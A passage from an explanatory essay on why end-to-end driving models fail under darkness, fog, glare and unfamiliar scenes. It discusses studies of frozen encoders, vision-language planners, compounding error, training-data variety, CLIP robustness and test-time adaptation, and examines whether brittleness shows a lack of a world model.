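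Fine-tuning the encoder removed most of the protection, probably because of shortcut learning. Fine-tuning rewards any cue that works in ordinary footage, including cues that fail in snow. It raised the score on NAVSIM's standard test by only 0.4 points, from 86.4 to 86.8.

The frozen encoder did much less for difficult traffic. On the 244 hard scenes, it raised LTF's score only from 68.9 to 70.6.

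### Driving models built on language models

Some newer driving models start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Developers then train it to output a path, often with a written reason for it. In robustness tests, the path error of these models often hardly changes.

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model of this type from NVIDIA, where they both work. It plans the car's path as 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes with eight kinds of image damage: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, a darkened image and a brightened one. On clean images, its points were on average 2.00 metres from where the human driver went. Darkening the images to 40 per cent of their brightness raised this to 2.06 metres, dense fog raised it to 2.09, and the heaviest noise raised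 it to 2.30. For comparison, continuing straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 6.32 metres.

The plans themselves changed more than these averages suggest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also compared each plan from a damaged image with the plan from the clean one, and counted how often the two differed by more than 5 metres. In darkness this happened in 51.7 per cent of scenes, and in the heaviest noise in 70.6 per cent. They describe such a difference as enough to carry a car across several lanes at motorway speed. But by their definition, the figure combines the differences at all 64 points:

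√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²) > 5 m

If every point moved by the same distance d, this would be 8d, so the threshold corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. If the gap grew steadily from zero, the last point would be about 1.1 metres away, well short of a lane's width.

Shifts of that size hardly affect an average error of 2 metres, because some bring the plan closer to the human's path. As a rough guide, a shift of 0.6 metres in a random direction turns an error of 2 metres into √(2² + 0.6²), or about 2.09 metres. So Alpamayo's plans may still depend on the picture, even though its error rises only slightly.

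The written reasons also changed in 39 per cent of scenes in darkness. In one noisy scene, the model had first planned to keep its distance from the car in front, then planned to carry on because nothing needed attention. When the reason changed, the combined difference between the two plans averaged 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres per point, compared with 4.1 metres in total when the wording stayed the same. Some of this may happen because the model draws each word at random according to its probability. Priyadershi and Frtunikj fixed the random draws, but a slight change in the probabilities can still make the model choose a different word and lead to a different plan. Even the faintest noise changed 18 per cent of the reasons while raising the average path error by only a centimetre.

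In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) found a clearer breaking point. Their model of the same name combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They tested it, a camera-only version, and their own reconstructions of two other models, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on 5,689 recorded frames at three levels of darkness.

| Model | Path error, clean | Mild darkness | Medium | Severe | Collisions, clean → severe |
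|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 m | 0.39 m | 0.40 m | 0.91 m | 0.14% → 0.46% |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | 0.43 m | 0.51 m | 0.56 m | 0.89 m | 0.18% → 0.45% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.82 m | 0.79 m | 0.94 m | 0.29% → 0.54% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.09 m | 1.09 m | 1.09 m | 0.58% → 0.56% |

In mild and medium darkness, the full RoboDriveVLM was almost unaffected while the camera-only version got worse, so the other sensors were probably making up for the camera. Lidar works in the dark, so Liao and colleagues left its data undamaged in this test, and the full model's input still contained the positions of nearby objects. Even so, in severe darkness the full model's error more than doubled, its collision rate more than tripled, and it did no better than the camera-only version.

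Collision rates can also rise sharply when path error barely changes. VAD, an older camera-based planner in the same comparison, had an average path error of 0.72 metres on clean images and 0.77 metres in darkness, but its collision rate roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.45 per cent.

### When the picture hardly matters

OpenEMMA is the most stable of the four models in the darkness test, and also the least accurate. Its path error stayed between 1.07 and 1.11 metres in all 18 combinations of type of image damage and severity, including fog, snow and rain.

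The small rise from OpenEMMA's clean score of 0.95 metres probably has little to do with what the camera recorded. When Liao and colleagues kept the images clean but damaged the text instructions, for example by removing letters or adding a driver's command at the end, OpenEMMA's error was 1.06 to 1.10 metres, almost the same as with damaged images. The model first turns the camera image into a written description, then predicts the car's future speed and steering from that description and five seconds of past motion. If the prediction depends mostly on the past motion, darkness can't increase the error much.

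*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how much one driving model, Impromptu-VLA, relies on its camera image by removing it. The model normally receives one front-camera image and a text summary of the car's last three seconds of motion. On recorded drives, its average path error was 0.311 metres with the image and 0.333 metres without it, a rise of 7 per cent. When random noise replaced the image, the error was 0.323 metres.

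A model can do this well without an image because the recorded motion already contains much of the answer. A human about to stop at a red light has usually begun to brake, so a model that continues the braking will produce a path close to the human's.

He and colleagues then tested the same model in closed loop, in simulated scenes that would end in a crash unless the car reacted. Without the image, its safety score fell by 14.6 per cent, from 1.555 to 1.328. In one scene with a stationary car in its path, the model braked when it had the image and drove on when it didn't. But even with the image, it collided in 76.6 per cent of the scenes, against 79.3 per cent without it.

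So a small rise in error under darkness or fog is hard to interpret without a third measurement, the error with no image at all. One can then express the damage as a share of what the image was worth:

(error with altered image − error with clean image) / (error with no image − error with clean image)

He and colleagues also blurred the images by shrinking them by 90 per cent and enlarging them again. On recordings, the path error rose from 0.311 to 0.319 metres. That is an increase of only 2.6 per cent, but having the image reduces the error by only 0.022 metres in total, so the blur removed about 36 per cent of its benefit. In closed loop, the blur lowered the safety score to 1.066, a drop more than twice as large as the one from having no image. The blurred image apparently misled the model, a sign of brittleness that barely showed in the test on recordings.

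The closed-loop scores also need some caution. When He and colleagues cut the model's internal version of the image into large blocks and shuffled them, the safety score rose by 8 per cent. They suggest the scrambled scene made the model drive more cautiously. If scrambling can raise the score, a 15 per cent fall is only moderate evidence that the model was using the image well beforehand.

Wang and colleagues didn't test their planners without images either, so the drop of 1.0 per cent with the frozen encoder could also mean that the planner was largely ignoring the images. That is less likely here, because NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a planner could handle by holding its speed. Restyling the images made the original LTF much worse, so that planner at least was using them.

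### Confidence in a damaged picture

A model that became less confident when its camera images got worse could slow the car down or hand over control. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence drops this way in five models, including a newer Alpamayo. The models answered questions about driving scenes instead of planning paths. The images were either clean or had added glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears.

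On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, damaging the pictures changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. But the models scored only 45.5 to 55.8 per cent with undamaged pictures, on questions with two to four possible answers. Some of the questions may be answerable from the wording and a knowledge of traffic rules, in which case damaging the picture would make little difference.

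To test how well a confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones, Mammen and colleagues also measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 50 per cent. On the theory questions, this probability was between 49 and 57 per cent for the five models with clean images and about the same with damaged ones.

Answers to a second set of questions, about the number, type and position of objects, depended more on the image. Glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent, and that of the newer Alpamayo from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent. The accuracy of DriveFusionQA, a model trained specifically for questions about driving, rose slightly from 35.3 to 36.4 per cent. The artificial glare is a bright spot that saturates part of the picture, so some of the lost accuracy is due to the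 glare hiding information.

Qwen3.5's confidence didn't fall when glare made it less accurate. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 percentage points on clean images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, which is likely with gaps this large, its average confidence was about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent with glare. Priyadershi and Frtunikj noticed something similar in Alpamayo, whose written reasons described the road ahead as clear just as firmly when the image was badly damaged.

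### How errors compound in closed loop

Tests on recordings also leave out compounding error, the tendency of one mistake by a behaviour-cloned model to make the next more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, and let ε be the rate at which the model chooses a different action from the human, averaged over the situations that the human encounters. Count each bad step as a cost of 1. If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected cost would be Tε. With compounding, Ross and Bagnell proved that

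cost of the model ≤ cost of the human + T²ε

A model that drives for 20 seconds at ten steps a second takes 200 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, it would make 0.2 bad steps on average if errors didn't compound. The bound allows up to 40 more bad steps than the human makes.

The square appears because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at every step, and the car never recovers from one. A mistake at the first step then costs 200 bad steps, one at the second step costs 199, and so on:

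0.001 × (200 + 199 + … + 1) = 20.1

The bound is about twice as high because ε is an average over the whole drive. An average of 0.001 over 200 steps could also mean a 20 per cent chance of a mistake at the first step and none later, which gives the bound of 0.2 × 200 = 40.

A worst-case bound doesn't show that any actual car behaves like this. It allows for a car that never recovers, whereas a car that drifts slightly towards the kerb can usually steer back. If every mistake lasted at most 20 steps, the expected number of bad steps would be at most 200 × 0.001 × 20, which is 4. To teach this kind of quick recovery, Bojarski and colleagues trained their network on shifted views with steering that brought the car back within two seconds. The bound also counts a slight wobble the same as a collision.

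A change in appearance is a separate problem because it raises the error rate, ε, even before the car makes a mistake. Engineers normally measure ε on images like those in training. If it rose from 0.001 to 0.005 at night, the bound would reach 200 bad steps out of 200 and would no longer rule anything out.

How far errors compound depends on the model and the change. In simulator tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the small networks finished nearly all their drives with altered white balance, so they were mostly correcting their own errors. With false colours, however, one of them failed most of its drives. Mallak and Maalouf found a drop of about 31 per cent from day to night in closed-loop driving, much larger than any in navdream. But their models, roads and scoring differed too, so compounding may not be the reason.

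## Does broader training make driving models robust?

The 31 per cent drop at night that Mallak and Maalouf found is an average over models with very different training. Their most robust model had learned to steer from daytime footage alone, yet it scored 92.1 per cent on rural roads at night. To find out why some models are more robust than others, they varied the network's design, the amount of training footage and the conditions in it, and whether the model used a frozen pretrained encoder.

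### Fifteen unfamiliar conditions

The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. When the model steers away from the recorded path, VISTA redraws the camera image from the car's new position. The test is therefore closed-loop, with images that look like photographs. Each run lasts up to 200 steps, and the model succeeds if it completes them all. VISTA ends a run early if, for instance, the car leaves the road.

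The main training set had 14 recordings of rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the other road users. Each of the 15 test conditions changed one, two or three of five factors: location (city instead of countryside), season, weather (rain or snow), time of day (night), and other road users (animals instead of cars).

Two of the networks learned from this footage alone: a convolutional network, which combines small local patterns in an image, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Three more models each put a small transformer on top of a frozen encoder. The encoders were DINO, which learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP and BLIP-2, which learned from images with text. The table gives average success in per cent.

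| Model | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 41 | 41 | 39 | 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63 | 56 | 49 | 17 ms |
| With frozen DINO | 86 | 82 | 85 | 40 ms |
| With frozen CLIP | 87 | 85 | 89 | 67 ms |
| With frozen BLIP-2 | 89 | 88 | 90 | 2,355 ms |

In familiar conditions, the convolutional network, the plain transformer and the BLIP-2 model all scored 100 per cent. All five models used the same driving footage, so the large difference in unfamiliar conditions must come from the encoders, which agrees with the frozen-encoder result on navdream. The encoders' broader training may not be the only cause, because they are also much larger networks.

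A transformer performed worse when given the last 16 frames instead of one, scoring only 61 per cent in familiar conditions and almost the same after one change. Mallak and Maalouf describe such models as more resilient to a first change, but this one already failed about four runs in ten in familiar conditions, so its score had less room to fall.

Each 200-step run lasts only 6.7 seconds at 30 frames per second, which leaves little time for errors to compound. The BLIP-2 model scored 88.5 per cent averaged over all 15 conditions. If it failed at a constant rate, it would get through a full minute, or nine runs, only about a third of the time (0.885⁹ ≈ 0.33). The plain transformer, which scored 57.2 per cent, would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

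The BLIP-2 model also takes over two seconds to process each frame. At 50 km/h, a real car would travel 33 metres between decisions, so the simulator must have paused while the model ran. DINO is more practical because it takes 40 milliseconds per frame and its average is only 4.5 points lower.

### Which change matters more than how many

The BLIP-2 model did slightly better with three changes than with one because each average covers only a few conditions, which differ greatly in difficulty. Five conditions had one change, seven had two and three had three. The model scored 99.1 per cent on snowy winter roads, where both season and weather had changed, but 60.6 per cent in a city on a dry summer day, where only the type of scene had changed. Its main weakness was therefore new road layouts rather than changes in appearance.

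In the city, however, it scored better at night (84.8 per cent) and in rain (80.7 per cent) than on a dry day. Mallak and Maalouf noticed a similar pattern across their models and suggest that street lighting may bring out the edges a model needs. That could be part of the reason, but the daytime scenes may also contain harder driving. VISTA's scenes come from recordings, and those made at night are unlikely to show exactly the same streets and traffic as those made during the day.

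Some of the seasonal results are also odd. Scores fell by an average of 15.2 per cent when models trained on summer drives were tested in spring, but by 84.6 per cent when the training drives were from autumn. Spring roads can't differ that much more from autumn roads than from summer roads. The one autumn model that Mallak and Maalouf describe was trained on a single recording, so the 84.6 per cent figure may reflect peculiarities of that drive.

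### More footage or more varied footage

Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from training on 14 recordings instead of five, but the five were from spring and the 14 from summer, so the season changed as well. When both sets were from summer, the plain transformer's average success rate rose by 4.8 points, from 52.4 to 57.2 per cent. The extra footage didn't help when one condition changed (65 per cent before, 63 after), but it raised success from 36 to 49 per cent when three changed. A transformer trained on one autumn recording averaged 51.5 per cent, nearly as much as the one trained on five summer recordings.

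Mallak and Maalouf also trained separate versions of the transformer on snow, spring and summer, using five recordings for each. The snow version appeared to cope best with a single change, scoring 98 per cent, compared with 77 for the spring version and 65 for the summer one. They conclude that a model trained in harsh conditions learns to ignore superficial differences, and recommend training on snow for cars that will mostly face one change at a time.

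But the single-factor tests differed between the three versions. Season and weather count as separate factors, so going from a snowy winter road to a dry road in another season is two changes. Only one of the study's 16 conditions, the same snowy road with animals in place of cars, differs from the snow training in a single factor. Swapping the road users was one of the mildest changes for the other models too. After two changes, the snow-trained and summer-trained versions were almost equal, at 49 and 50 per cent, so the case for training on snow is weak.

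Another experiment added whole conditions to the training of the BLIP-2 model, first rural summer nights and then a city by day as well.

| Test condition | Rural day only | Rural night added | City day added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer day | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.9 |
| City, summer day | 60.6 | 70.1 | now in training |
| City, summer day, rain | 80.7 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| Rural, summer night, animals | 86.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
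| Rural, winter day, snow | 99.1 | 99.4 | 94.1 |

Training on footage of dark country roads, which included no city driving, raised the score in the city from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. The second kind of light may have made the model stop relying on a cue that worked only on rural roads by day. The gain may also be partly due to chance. With 100 runs per condition, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable because the models drove the same routes.

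Adding real city footage had a larger effect on city driving in rain, where success rose from 78.7 to 93.1 per cent, but it lowered the score on snow by 5 points. Adding night footage lowered the score on rural nights with animals from 86.2 to 80.8 per cent. More varied training data therefore helped most when it included the conditions the model handled badly, and its other effects were hard to predict.

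### Errors inside the training range

If narrow training data fully explained the brittleness, a model should be reliable across any range of conditions that its training covered evenly. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) tested this with object recognition in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*. They rendered about half a million images from 440 computer models of objects in 11 categories, showing each object from 1,000 random camera positions and under one to four lamps of random position, size and colour. Every object had the same surface material and the same background, so the networks couldn't use texture or scenery to tell objects apart.

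The test images came from the same distribution as the training data. Starting from a picture that a network had labelled correctly, a search program made slight random changes to the camera, always within the range of the training data, and rendered the results. It kept the images for which the network gave the right category the lowest probability, made new changes around those, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds.

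For ResNet18, a standard network, the program found a misclassified picture near 71 per cent of the correctly labelled ones by changing the camera, and near 42 per cent by changing the lighting. (*Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (2021), the first version of the paper, gives 33 per cent for lighting.) On average, the camera had to move only 1.8 per cent of its range. Broad pretraining reduced the two rates, but only to 58 and 36 per cent. A vision transformer did worse than either, at 85 and 65 per cent.

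These percentages show how often a deliberate search found an error, so they are not error rates. If a network misclassified only one in a hundred pictures close to the original, trying 100 of them at random would turn up an error 63 per cent of the time. There were also plenty of errors to find, since on random test pictures ResNet18 was right 75 per cent of the time and the vision transformer 58 per cent. People might struggle with some of the pictures too, because the objects appear at any angle and without their normal surfaces, but nobody tested people on the set.

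In another version of the paper, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment. They trained networks to separate two groups of points, where each point is a list of numbers. In group A every number lies between −10 and 10, and in group B between 20 and 40. The networks were over 99 per cent accurate on new random points, yet for all but very large training sets the search found an error near practically every point that they had classified correctly. Their high accuracy makes this result harder to dismiss than the earlier one.

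Suppose, for example, that a rule averages the 100 numbers in each point and chooses B if the average is above 5. In group A, the average of 100 random numbers is nearly always between −2 and 2, so the rule classifies almost every random point from A correctly. But a point whose numbers are all 8 also belongs to A, and the rule puts it in B. Random sampling will almost never produce such a point, so neither training nor an ordinary test can reveal the mistake. A comparable road scene might combine a low sun, wet asphalt and a dirty windscreen, which are each well represented in the recordings but hardly ever appear together.

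More data eventually removed these errors, but the amount needed grew steeply with the number of values per point. Going from 20 values to 100 multiplied it by almost 100, and with 500 values even 10 million training points weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the discovered errors to a training set of 100,000 points made no difference. Robustness also depended on the random starting values used in training. One network with 20 values per point had become robust, but when Madan and colleagues retrained it from different starting values, the search again found errors near 99 per cent of the points.

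A car's camera supplies millions of values per frame, but they are strongly related, and a driving task may not behave like two boxes of random numbers. Still, the experiment shows that a model can score well on a random sample from its training range and be unsafe in parts of that range.

### Are web-trained encoders robust, or have they seen it all before?

The frozen encoders in VISTA were trained on far broader data than any driving dataset contains. CLIP learned to match images from the web with their captions, using 400 million pairs in its original version. It can sort pictures into categories without further training by checking which description fits best. Its accuracy also drops unusually little when the pictures change. On a newer set of photographs of the same categories, most networks trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses about 6.

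Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. A network that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on unusual ones too, so they corrected for this. Let β(a) be the accuracy on the unusual pictures that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained network with accuracy a on ordinary ones. A network's effective robustness is then

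ρ = accuracy on unusual pictures − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures)

To test whether learning from language makes CLIP robust, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues found the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with category labels. The network trained with text was no more robust than the other. The size of CLIP's training set could not explain its robustness either, since earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The researchers conclude that the variety of CLIP's images is the main cause, and that captions help only indirectly, by removing the need to label such a varied collection by hand.

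Varied training data makes robustness harder to measure. A collection of 400 million web images is likely to contain pictures very similar to those in the test, and the test then no longer measures how well the network handles anything new. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) checked this with a test set of black-and-white sketches. About 3.1 per cent of the sketches had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images used to train versions of CLIP, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet. CLIP recognised 35 per cent of the sketches that had no close counterpart in its training data and up to 69 per cent of those with a duplicate.

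They then retrained CLIP without the similar images. For each test sketch, they deleted every image in the web collection that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet picture was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ImageNet-trained network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14 per cent. CLIP's lead over such a network therefore shrank from roughly 36 points to 31, so close look-alikes accounted for about 15 per cent of the original lead.

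That doesn't show how CLIP would do with a style it had never seen. The deletion might remove a sketch of a dog that resembled one in the test, but sketches of cats and chairs stayed in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that deleting a whole style is hard because it has no clear boundary, so someone would have to decide, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch.

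*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained only on natural images with models also trained on every other style except the one being tested. The extra styles raised accuracy in four of five test styles, in one case from 19.5 to 30.1 per cent, and made almost no difference in the fifth. The models were still less accurate than one that had seen similar examples. Some additions slightly reduced accuracy, including on clip art, when infographics and quick doodles were added to a mixture that already included paintings.

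A less expected result of the same experiments was that models did better on categories they had never seen in the test style if they had seen none of that style than if they had seen it for other categories. A driving dataset could have the same problem if all its night footage came from empty roads, because a model might learn to associate darkness with not needing to brake. Nobody has shown that this happens in the driving models discussed here, but it would fit the BLIP-2 model's lower score on night roads with animals after training on night roads with cars.

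An encoder that handles snow may have learned something general, or it may just have seen millions of snowy pictures. The difference matters little to a car maker, but it matters more to the argument about world models and for conditions that are rare even on the web, such as a particular camera's flare pattern in low sun.

### Adapting to a new place

Since no training set covers everything, some researchers try to adapt a trained model to the conditions it meets. One way is to collect footage in a new city and retrain the model on it before deploying cars there. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Qualcomm propose a method for this. They argue that a planner built on a language model won't necessarily drive well in a new place.

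Their system learns a library of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new scene, it estimates a path from the most similar library entries and measures how uncertain that estimate is. In a new city, engineers can use these estimates in place of the correct paths when they retrain the original planner. During the initial training, the method gives difficult scenes extra weight so that the many easy ones don't dominate.

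### Adapting while the car drives

Retraining beforehand is no use against a fog bank that nobody predicted. Test-time adaptation changes the model during use, without labels and without going back to the training data. In that respect it resembles the eye's adjustment to a tint. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, a different group from the one behind the CLIP study, built such a method for driving models. It adjusts only the learned scale and shift in some of the normalisation layers, about one in 10,000 of the model's parameters. (The paper says 0.11 per cent, but its own parameter counts give 0.011.)

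With no correct answers available, the method needs another signal to tell it which way to adjust. It uses two. One is the model's uncertainty about what it sees. If the model gives probability q to an object being present, its uncertainty is

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability q is highest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.69 with natural logarithms, and falls to 0.20 at q = 0.95. Damaged images tend to push probabilities towards 0.5, so the method adjusts the model to move them closer to 0 or 1. Used alone, this is risky because the model can become more certain of a mistake.

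The other signal is the distance between the position the model predicted for the car a moment ago and the position the car actually reached. The method adds the square of this distance to the uncertainty and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum. It limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average and undoes any adjustment that fails to improve the earlier prediction.

Fang, Cui and colleagues tested six planners on recorded drives with severe random noise added to the images. They measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

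recovery = (error with noise − error after adapting) / (error with noise − error on clean images)

| Planner | Clean | With noise | After adapting | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 5.29 m | 4.60 m | 34.3% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.38 m | 1.25 m | 29.5% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 0.80 m | 0.76 m | 18.2% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 m | 1.50 m | 1.40 m | 26.5% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 0.77 m | 0.74 m | 15.0% |
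| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.65 m | 0.63 m | 94.8% |

The planners recovered 36.4 per cent of their lost path accuracy on average, but this average gives the 2 centimetres that CoIRL-AD lost and regained as much weight as the 69 centimetres that ST-P3 regained. Excluding CoIRL-AD, the average for the other five planners is 24.7 per cent. The collision rate recovered by 30 per cent on average. With other kinds of damage, average recovery of path accuracy was 58 per cent in fog, 26 per cent in snow and 25 per cent under changed brightness.

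The two signals can conflict. When UniAD used only the comparison of positions, with all the safeguards on, its path error improved but its collision rate was slightly worse than with no adaptation. It also had slightly more collisions when it used both signals without the step that undoes bad adjustments. With both signals and all the safeguards, adaptation removed about 35 per cent of the increase in collisions.

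Tests on recordings probably overstate how well this method works. The car in a recording follows the human driver's steering, so comparing the model's last prediction with the car's position effectively shows the model what the human did a moment earlier. When the model itself is steering, the car goes roughly where the model planned to go. If the plan drifted towards the kerb, the car's motion would still match it almost perfectly, and the comparison would not reveal the error. The main evidence from closed-loop driving is a single simulated case, in which the unadapted UniAD scraped a car that cut in and the adapted one finished the route without a recorded collision.

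Adaptation also takes time. Each frame needs only about 20 milliseconds of calculation on average, but the improvement builds up over many frames. In one scene with altered brightness, the planned paths became gradually more sensible between the seventh frame and the fifteenth. A driver who comes out of a tunnel into low sun may have to brake before the plans improve. In a separate test on NAVSIM, where the method could make only one adjustment before each plan, seven planners recovered an average of 9.3 per cent of the score they had lost to noise.

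## Does brittleness show that a model has no world model?

Frozen encoders and more varied footage made driving models more robust by changing how the models process an image. Neither repair taught a model to predict what other road users will do. Yet a common argument treats failure in unfamiliar light as a sign that this ability is missing. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Driving models fail when a familiar road looks different, and people mostly don't.
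2. People cope because they have a world model, which tells them what to expect when they can't see well.
3. So a driving model that fails in this way has no world model.

Cummings comes closest to holding all three. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that a self-driving car may handle the same road quite differently at different times of day, possibly because of the sun's angle. She adds that the AI in these cars can't understand context, or the unobserved factors that a person would consider. Her earlier claim that machine learning lacks top-down reasoning links the two points.

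In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that safety in a driverless car depends too much on what the training data happened to contain and too little on reasoning. A person who has hardly ever seen a parade can work out that it's best to stop and wait, while a system trained on individual pedestrians may not recognise the crowd. But he concedes that snow and rain had become less of a problem since 2016, so his argument is more about unusual events than changes in appearance.

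The computer scientist Yann LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and he credits the world model that the teenager already has. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models for robots, reports his view that people form such models through visual experience. On that view, the human advantage also comes from data, which people gather before their first driving lesson.

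### Twenty hours of lessons after years of looking

The writer who debated Byrnes on LessWrong thinks it unfair to compare a learner's 20 or 30 hours of driving with the miles a network needs when trained from scratch, because the learner also has those earlier years of experience.

The post cites as evidence a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple platform game with its visual clues removed. Ladders no longer looked like ladders, for instance, and monsters became plain blocks. When the researchers masked the main clues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Losing most of these clues had little effect on a learning program that had never relied on them, though the program was tested on a smaller game.

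Masking the clues mostly changed how the game looked, not how it worked, yet it made people about ten times slower. They were slow because the picture no longer triggered their expectations about ladders and monsters, not because they had no world model. The players were learning a new game, so the result doesn't transfer directly to experienced drivers, but it shows that a learner can have a rich world model and still depend heavily on how things look.

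Byrnes doubts that experience alone makes the difference. If it did, engineers could train an existing general-purpose algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then give it 30 hours in a car. He argues that this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing, so someone would have done it by now if it worked.

The other writer doubts it would be so easy, partly because the resulting model might not fit in a car's computer. They give a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it, could match human driving after about two years of varied real driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. The writer also concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for training world models that keep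 learning from new experience.

The program Dreamer 4 is a small-scale example of learning by watching first. According to the post, it learned to simulate Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play. When only 100 of those hours included the player's keyboard and mouse inputs, it still gained most of the ability to predict the effects of actions that it would have had with inputs for every hour. It then practised inside its own simulation. Byrnes doesn't think such results close the gap with people, because he counts practice in a simulation as practice too.

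He also points out that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that, unlike driving, don't directly require sight. This suggests that the volume of visual data people take in explains little of human intelligence.

The dispute is about how much data a learner needs to acquire a world model. Even if Byrnes is right that today's algorithms need far too much, a particular car could still have a good world model, learned from a huge amount of data, and fail at dusk for some other reason.

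### Seeing and predicting can fail separately

A simple planner with a world model works in two stages. An encoder e turns the image x into a description z of the scene, and a predictor g uses that description and a possible action a to work out what happens next:

z = e(x)

next z = g(z, a)

Suppose that the predictor g is perfect, but a yellow filter makes the encoder e label the road as grass, as in the toy detector. The predictor then correctly predicts what would happen to a car in the middle of a field, and the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily. Even if "world model" is defined widely enough to include the encoder, this failure gives no information about the predictor.

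A system can also be robust without a world model. A detector that compares the blue in neighbouring patches by their ratio finds the edge of the road through the filter, but it predicts nothing. In the VISTA tests, a planner with a frozen DINO encoder completed about 84 per cent of its runs in unfamiliar conditions, although its training only required it to copy steering. It might have learned some prediction along the way, but the result does not depend on that.

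How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

P(failure | no world model) / P(failure | world model)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain tint makes 60 per cent of planners without a world model fail, and 50 per cent of planners with one. Failure is then 1.2 times as likely without a world model, so a person who thought a planner equally likely to have one or lack one should be only 55 per cent confident that it lacks one after seeing it fail. If the tint made only 5 per cent of planners with a world model fail, failure would be 12 times as likely without one, and the same person should be 92 per cent confident. Brittleness is therefore strong evidence that a planner lacks a world model only when a world model would normally prevent the failure.

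### Failures of memory and prediction

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a driver with a world model expects her to come out on the other side. According to *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026), most end-to-end driving systems tie a road user's existence to what the sensors currently detect. If the pedestrian stays hidden for long, she can disappear from the system's predictions and then from its plans, even in perfect daylight.

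Their own system keeps a record of each road user while it is hidden. To train and test the system, they had to extend nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, with labels for road users that the sensors can't observe. So this gap in the world model may also come from the training data. If the labels cover only visible road users, keeping track of hidden ones does little to reduce a network's training error.

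Cummings describes another failure of prediction in her article for IEEE Spectrum. In June 2022, a robotaxi run by Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The other car was going too fast for a turn to be physically possible. It drove straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers. The robotaxi's sensors had detected the other car, so the error was in predicting what that car would do next.

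Cummings's account of a March 2023 crash fits her thesis less well. A Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus, and the company blamed a faulty model that had estimated where the rear of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary one. The system also rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly. Cummings says machine learning lacks expectations that fill in for the senses, but this car had one and relied on it too much.

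### A proof that robust agents need a causal model

A theorem seems to support the argument from brittleness. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

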